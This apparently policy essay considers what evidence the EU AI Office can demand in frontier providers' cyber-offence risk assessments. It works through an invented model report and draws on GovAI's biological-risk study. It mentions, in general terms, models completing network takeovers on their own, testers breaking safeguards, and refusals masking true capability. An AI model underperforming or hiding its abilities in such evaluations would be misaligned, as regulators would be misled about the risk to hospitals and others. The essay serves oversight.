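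A rough calculation shows when a further test is worth its cost. Suppose that, after testing, there is still an 8% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. In the invented hospital example, that ability would add EUR 760 million of expected harm a year, or EUR 380 million if it took six months for anyone to notice. An 8% chance of that six-month loss is an expected harm of about EUR 30 million. A better test with an even chance of revealing the ability would reduce this by half, or about EUR 15 million, assuming the provider then prevented the harm, so a test costing EUR 500,000 would be easy to justify. If the remaining chance were only 1 in 10,000, the same test would reduce expected harm by about EUR 19,000, and its cost would be disproportionate.

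The legal test gives the regulator more leeway than this calculation does, because it rules out only a clear imbalance. Mougan and colleagues also note that regulators have some discretion in complex technical assessments that a court couldn't easily repeat. In a close case, the AI Office can probably defend a demand for more testing if it records its reasons.

Purposive interpretation stops a provider from meeting the wording of a measure with uninformative evidence. But a company facing a fine could object that it had no way of knowing what the Office would read into the text. The Office should therefore rely freely on the Code's purpose when it asks questions or writes guidance, and more cautiously when it imposes penalties.

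A regulator can therefore reasonably expect a provider to supply the least burdensome evidence that would leave a qualified outsider confident that the risk is acceptable. The outsider should have to be more confident when the model is closer to a tier or when a mistake would be harder to reverse.

A provider's size should affect who produces the evidence more than how much confidence the regulator requires, because an attack on a hospital is just as harmful when a small company built the model the criminals used. The Code allows small and medium-sized companies to comply in simpler ways and to ask the AI Office for support with external evaluations.

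### Evidence for three situations

| Situation | What would suffice | What would not | What should reopen the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the tier | Repeated failure on easy tasks, after checks for refusals and broken tools; brief scenarios; a wide gap between the result and the tier | General benchmark scores; an assurance from the developer; failures caused by refusals | A new version or tool that lets the model pass the easy tasks; evidence that a similar model is more capable than its tests showed |
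| Near the tier, or of uncertain ability | Tests matched to each scenario, on several networks; results that have levelled off as the budget rises; an independent external evaluation; a stated margin; a range for the expected harm | A few runs on one network; a benchmark that most models nearly solve; an unexplained "moderate" | A score or event that the provider named in advance; a better elicitation method; an incident or near miss with a similar model |
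| Above the tier, relying on safeguards | A comparison of expected harm with and without safeguards; a long attempt by skilled people to break them; tests of user vetting, theft protection and response times; an external evaluation; a higher tier that the model hasn't reached | Refusal rates on a fixed list of requests; a description of vetting that nobody has tested; the argument that competitors sell the same ability | A reusable bypass; stolen parameters or accounts; more misuse than the provider forecast; release to a wider group |

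Even a model in the first row normally needs an independent external evaluation, but the evaluation can be modest because the evaluator only has to confirm a clear failure.

A model whose ability is uncertain belongs in the second row, even if its provider is sure it is weak. If good tests don't settle whether a model has reached the tier, the provider should assume it has, as OpenAI did with Astra. This default also gives companies a reason to improve their tests, because under the opposite rule a company would benefit from not knowing what its model can do.

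Irreversible releases need stronger evidence. *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, 16 November 2026), a statement by the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers, calls for stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. For cyber offence, the obvious case is publishing a model's parameters. A model that would be in the first row as an online service should have to meet the second row's capability requirements before anyone can download it.

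### Judging an invented file

Suppose a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report with a section on cyber offence. A model reaches the signatory's risk tier if it can take over a certain test network in at least half of all runs. The new model failed all eight runs, each with a budget of 20 million tokens. No external evaluator took part, and the signatory does not explain why. It rates the risk "moderate", states no safety margin and concludes that the risk is acceptable because the model is below the tier.

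If the model could take over the network half the time, it would fail eight times in a row only about 0.4% of the time. The eight failures are therefore fairly good evidence that the model hasn't reached that tier, provided the testers got the best out of it, so the small number of runs isn't the main weakness. If the tier began at one success in ten, eight failures would be unsurprising, with a probability of 43%.

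The token budget is a greater concern. Models were still improving on one of the AI Security Institute's ranges at 100 million tokens, five times what this provider allowed. If a model runs out of budget at step 20, the test doesn't show that it couldn't have reached the end. The choice of test is also doubtful, because failure to complete a takeover is weak evidence about whether a model could help professionals who need only a single exploit.

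The provider states no margin and no conditions under which its conclusion would lapse, and each omission is a plain failure to follow Measure 7.2. Not using an external evaluator may be lawful, but Measure 7.4 requires the provider to justify it. The Code allows the word "moderate", but the provider has not explained why it chose it.

The file doesn't justify the provider's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous either. The official should send back these questions:

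1. Who attacks whom in your scenarios, which steps does the model help with, and why is taking over this network a fair test of each?
2. When did you set the tier at half of all runs, and how much harm could a model do that succeeds in 40%?
3. How did the results change as you raised the token budget, and why did you stop at 20 million?
4. Where did each of the eight runs end, and did a refusal, a crash or a time limit end any of them? Please send all the records.
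5. How far did the model get when testers helped it past the step where it was stuck, fine-tuned it or let several copies work together?
6. Which external evaluators did you approach, when, and how did you allow for the lack of an outside test?
7. What range of yearly harm does "moderate" cover, and which assumption would change your decision if it were wrong?
8. How large is your safety margin, and how much did outsiders later improve on your own scores for earlier models?
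9. What result or event would make you withdraw your conclusion?

The provider should already have the records and reasoning needed to answer most of these questions. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, a record of key decisions and their reasons for choosing a state-of-the-art method, which the AI Office can request. Only the fifth question is likely to require much new testing, so the official could set a short deadline for the others and wait for those answers before insisting on an answer to the fifth.

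If every run ended within the first few steps and a larger budget made no difference, an external evaluation and a stated margin might complete the file. If several runs came within a few steps of a takeover, the model belongs in the second row of the table and needs a new round of tests. If the provider can't explain why it set the tier at half of all runs, the problem is in its Framework, and the Office should look at the provider's other models too.

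### What nobody can prove

A regulator can reasonably demand a narrow claim that somebody could refute. A provider might state, for example, that professional criminals with EUR 100,000 of computing and the tools available today would succeed in fewer than one in twenty attempts on networks of a given kind. It can then show the Office its tests, its margin and the result that would prove the claim wrong. The Office can't reasonably demand proof that a model lacks an ability, because a new tool or prompt might bring out an ability that testers failed to find.

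No one can supply a precise probability of a catastrophic attack. Ten years would pass without one about 90% of the time if the true chance were 1% a year, and about 60% of the time if it were 5%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore barely help anyone tell a tolerable risk from one five times as large, and no model stays on the market that long.

The Office can ask instead for a range, the assumptions behind it and the point at which the decision would change. Suppose the provider in the hospital example expects 60 criminal groups to use its model, with no gain in their success rate. Expected harm would be EUR 300 million a year, and would reach the limit of EUR 500 million at 100 groups. An official who can't judge whether 60 is right can still ask police and security firms whether 100 is plausible. For very large losses, where the average is least informative, the provider should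 name the scenario it is most worried about and the safeguards that would interrupt it.

Some of the uncertainty is about what people can do with a model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. This is close to what the Code means by lowering barriers to entry. A regulator can reasonably expect an uplift study when a model is near a tier and the provider's case depends on beginners gaining little. Since no study of realistic size can exclude every small effect, the Office should ask the provider to report the largest benefit that the results can't rule out.

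A regulator cannot reasonably expect perfect safeguards, so the AI Office should ask both how long testers took to find a bypass and how quickly the provider repaired it. A safeguard that experts broke in three weeks and the provider repaired in a day may still be adequate for an online service.

### What carries over from the study of biological risk

The most detailed proposals for evidence under the Code concern another of its named risks. GovAI, the research organisation formally called the Centre for the Governance of AI, published GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* on 19 October 2026. It found that the current rules give providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. This causes three problems:

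- Officials struggle to compare evaluations because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.
- Evaluations have focused on standard public release and paid less consistent attention to other settings, such as programmes that give trusted users special access.
- The AI Office has limited insight into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to worrying findings, both before and after release.

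The study makes nine recommendations in five priority areas. It recommends that providers evaluate trusted access, set up processes for monitoring and reporting, report how well safeguards withstand misuse, link each capability threshold to a named response, and report in a standard format how much a model helps people with biological tasks. Some of these measures would need new guidance from the Office or a revised Code.

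The finding on comparability applies fully to cyber offence, as the differences between companies' tiers show, but the problem is easier to solve there. Testers can't lawfully stage a biological attack from start to finish to see whether a model could help with it. They can stage a whole cyber-attack on a closed network, and a computer can record whether it worked. The drawback is that cyber tests go out of date quickly, so a standard format will last longer than a standard set of tasks. A useful format would give:

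- the number of runs and successes, and the furthest step reached
- the budget per run, the tools and the number of agents
- any help from humans
- whether defenders were active and safeguards switched off
- how long a skilled person needs for the same task

Trusted access deserves even more attention in cyber, because Anthropic and OpenAI both used it for some of their most capable or specialised models in 2026. According to Mondaq, companies used to restrict advanced models mainly for commercial reasons, whereas Anthropic cited the risk of misuse. A programme designed to select good customers may still admit bad ones, so the AI Office should ask for evidence that the vetting works and ask how much harm someone could do with a single stolen account before the provider noticed. The balance of risks and benefits may well differ from that in biology, because a provider can measure the benefit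 when vetted defenders repair flaws.

The third finding applies only partly to cyber offence. Outsiders know little about how companies escalate warnings, as the weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face showed. But cyber misuse leaves far more evidence than biological misuse. Criminals attack every day, victims report some of the attacks, and providers can count cases in their logs. The Office can therefore ask a provider to compare its forecast of misuse with what happened, at least for common kinds of attack. Such a comparison would reveal little about biological attacks, which are very rare.

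GovAI recommends naming a response for each threshold, which works well for cyber offence. The Code requires only a high-level description of the safeguards for each tier, and a provider could meet that requirement by writing "enhanced monitoring". A named response would specify who restricts access, within how many hours and on what evidence.

A standard measure of how much a model helps people is less suitable as the main result. It would show when a model makes a beginner competent, but not when a model carries out the whole attack itself, as both Astra models did in the UK test. A cyber report needs to cover both how much the model helps people and what it can do alone.

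A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the fix, whereas knowledge of how to make a dangerous pathogen stays dangerous for a very long time. Much of the evidence that a provider must keep confidential in a cyber report could therefore become public within months, and outside researchers could then check the original judgement.

### What providers fear

Providers have two serious complaints about demands like these. The first is the burden. Every extra test takes time from the few people who understand both hacking and AI, who also build the safeguards. The European Commission promotes the Code as a way to reduce paperwork and gain legal certainty, so a signatory that receives nine questions about every release might doubt that signing was worthwhile.

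The best reply is that heavy demands should fall on few companies. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. A provider can also refer to reports it has already sent, cover several closely linked models in one Model Report and reuse assessments that still apply.

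This reply holds only if the class stays small. The drafters warned that hundreds of models may pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the classification, or make clear that the duties concern only risks specific to frontier models. Until it does one of these, the Office should let providers of clearly weaker models file a short report, or the burden will become a real problem.

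The second complaint is that the evidence could leak. Evidence for a cyber assessment can include working exploits and unpatched vulnerabilities, so an office that collected it from every frontier developer would be an attractive target for spies. The Act's confidentiality rules forbid officials to disclose this material, but they don't prevent hackers from stealing it.

Providers generally can't leave dangerous material out of the Model Report, but the Code lets the AI Office specify a secure channel for receiving it. Officials could read the most dangerous records on an isolated computer at the provider's premises and take away only notes. They rarely need the working attack itself. To judge an argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability, they need to know how often the model succeeded, how much help it had and why the other runs failed. The Office could also learn at once that an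 unrepaired flaw exists, but receive the details only after the software's maker has fixed it.

### Common tests and common limits

Many researchers would rather have the regulator set the tests, and perhaps the limits, because companies' own tests and tiers are hard to compare. The Commission's advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it.

No public proposal for cyber offence under the Code seems to be as detailed as GovAI's for biology, but the Commission has started to pay for the components of one. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reports a EUR 9 million tender with six lots, including one on cybersecurity. According to AuftragSelect's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a listing on a German procurement site, contractors are to hold workshops with the AI Office and produce a risk model,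 scenarios and "corresponding thresholds". They will also develop tests that only the Commission can see.

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announces a contract under which the research organisation FAR.AI will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Capgemini's consortium for cyber offence has similar tasks under a parallel contract and probably holds the cybersecurity lot.

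The Office can also expect help from the Scientific Panel, whose 60 members have expertise that includes cyber offence and whose tasks include contributing to evaluation methods (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026). The European Commission expects its planned evaluation capacity to support the Office's regulatory work too.

The thresholds from the tender are meant to inform further work on evaluations, and the listing doesn't make them binding on providers. But once the Office has them, it will have a basis for asking why a company's tier is more permissive than the thresholds. It should publish at least their general form, because providers can't be expected to justify a difference from thresholds they haven't seen.

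Keeping test tasks secret prevents providers from training their models on them, but a provider that fails a secret test can't check whether the test was fair. The AI Office could publish the rules, the scoring and a few sample tasks, keep the rest secret, and let an outside expert examine the full test if a provider disputes the result.

The case against common limits is that a regulator will probably set them badly. Its pass mark would go out of date as fast as a provider's, and the same score means different things for a model with vetted users and one that anyone can download. The chapter's drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases, which is far too slow for updating a pass mark. Ongoing guidance from the Office, which they also recommended, could keep up better.

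This is a good argument against writing a test score into the rules, but a much weaker one against setting a limit on harm. How much damage to hospitals Europeans should tolerate is a political question, and a company's knowledge of its own model doesn't help to answer it. The answer also changes slowly. The AI Office could set a limit on how much a model may add to the yearly probability of, say, a billion-euro cyber-attack, and presume any added risk above that limit to be unacceptable. Each provider would then have to show how its tiers keep the risk below the limit. The estimates would be rough, but all the companies would at least be working to the same limit.

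### Are provider-written criteria circular?

Critics' more basic objection is that the provider writes the criteria that determine whether a risk is acceptable under the Code. A company could set its limit for the hospital example at EUR 5 billion a year, find that every model passes, and report that it had followed its Framework exactly.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that providers choose the measures they consider "appropriate" or state of the art and then justify their own choices. It accepts that this makes the rules more adaptable, but argues that it also invites differing interpretations and makes enforcement harder. The paper also reports complaints that leading American companies had privileged access near the end of the drafting and too much influence over the final text.

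The glossary supports part of the objection because it makes best practice depend on what providers do. If they all tested badly, bad testing would meet the standard. The state of the art is a better standard because it includes research by people who don't work for a provider.

The strongest reply is that the provider writes the criteria but doesn't have final authority over them. Measure 4.1 requires it to justify why they keep the risk acceptable, and nobody could credibly justify a limit of EUR 5 billion. Following the Code creates no presumption of compliance, so the Office can also find that a provider broke the law even if it fully met its own criteria.

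Regulators in other dangerous industries rely on arguments that companies write themselves. British nuclear operators, for example, prepare their own safety cases, but they also need a licence from the regulator before they can run a reactor. An AI provider can release its model before the AI Office has read the report. Defenders of the Code can therefore rely on this comparison only if the Office is willing to reject a provider's criteria afterwards.

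So far there is no public example of the AI Office questioning whether a provider's risk tiers are adequate. Legally, a provider cannot fulfil its duty just by meeting tiers it set itself, but in practice it may be able to as long as officials check nothing else. They could start with a case that needs no secret information, such as a provider whose models have already reached the highest of its published tiers.
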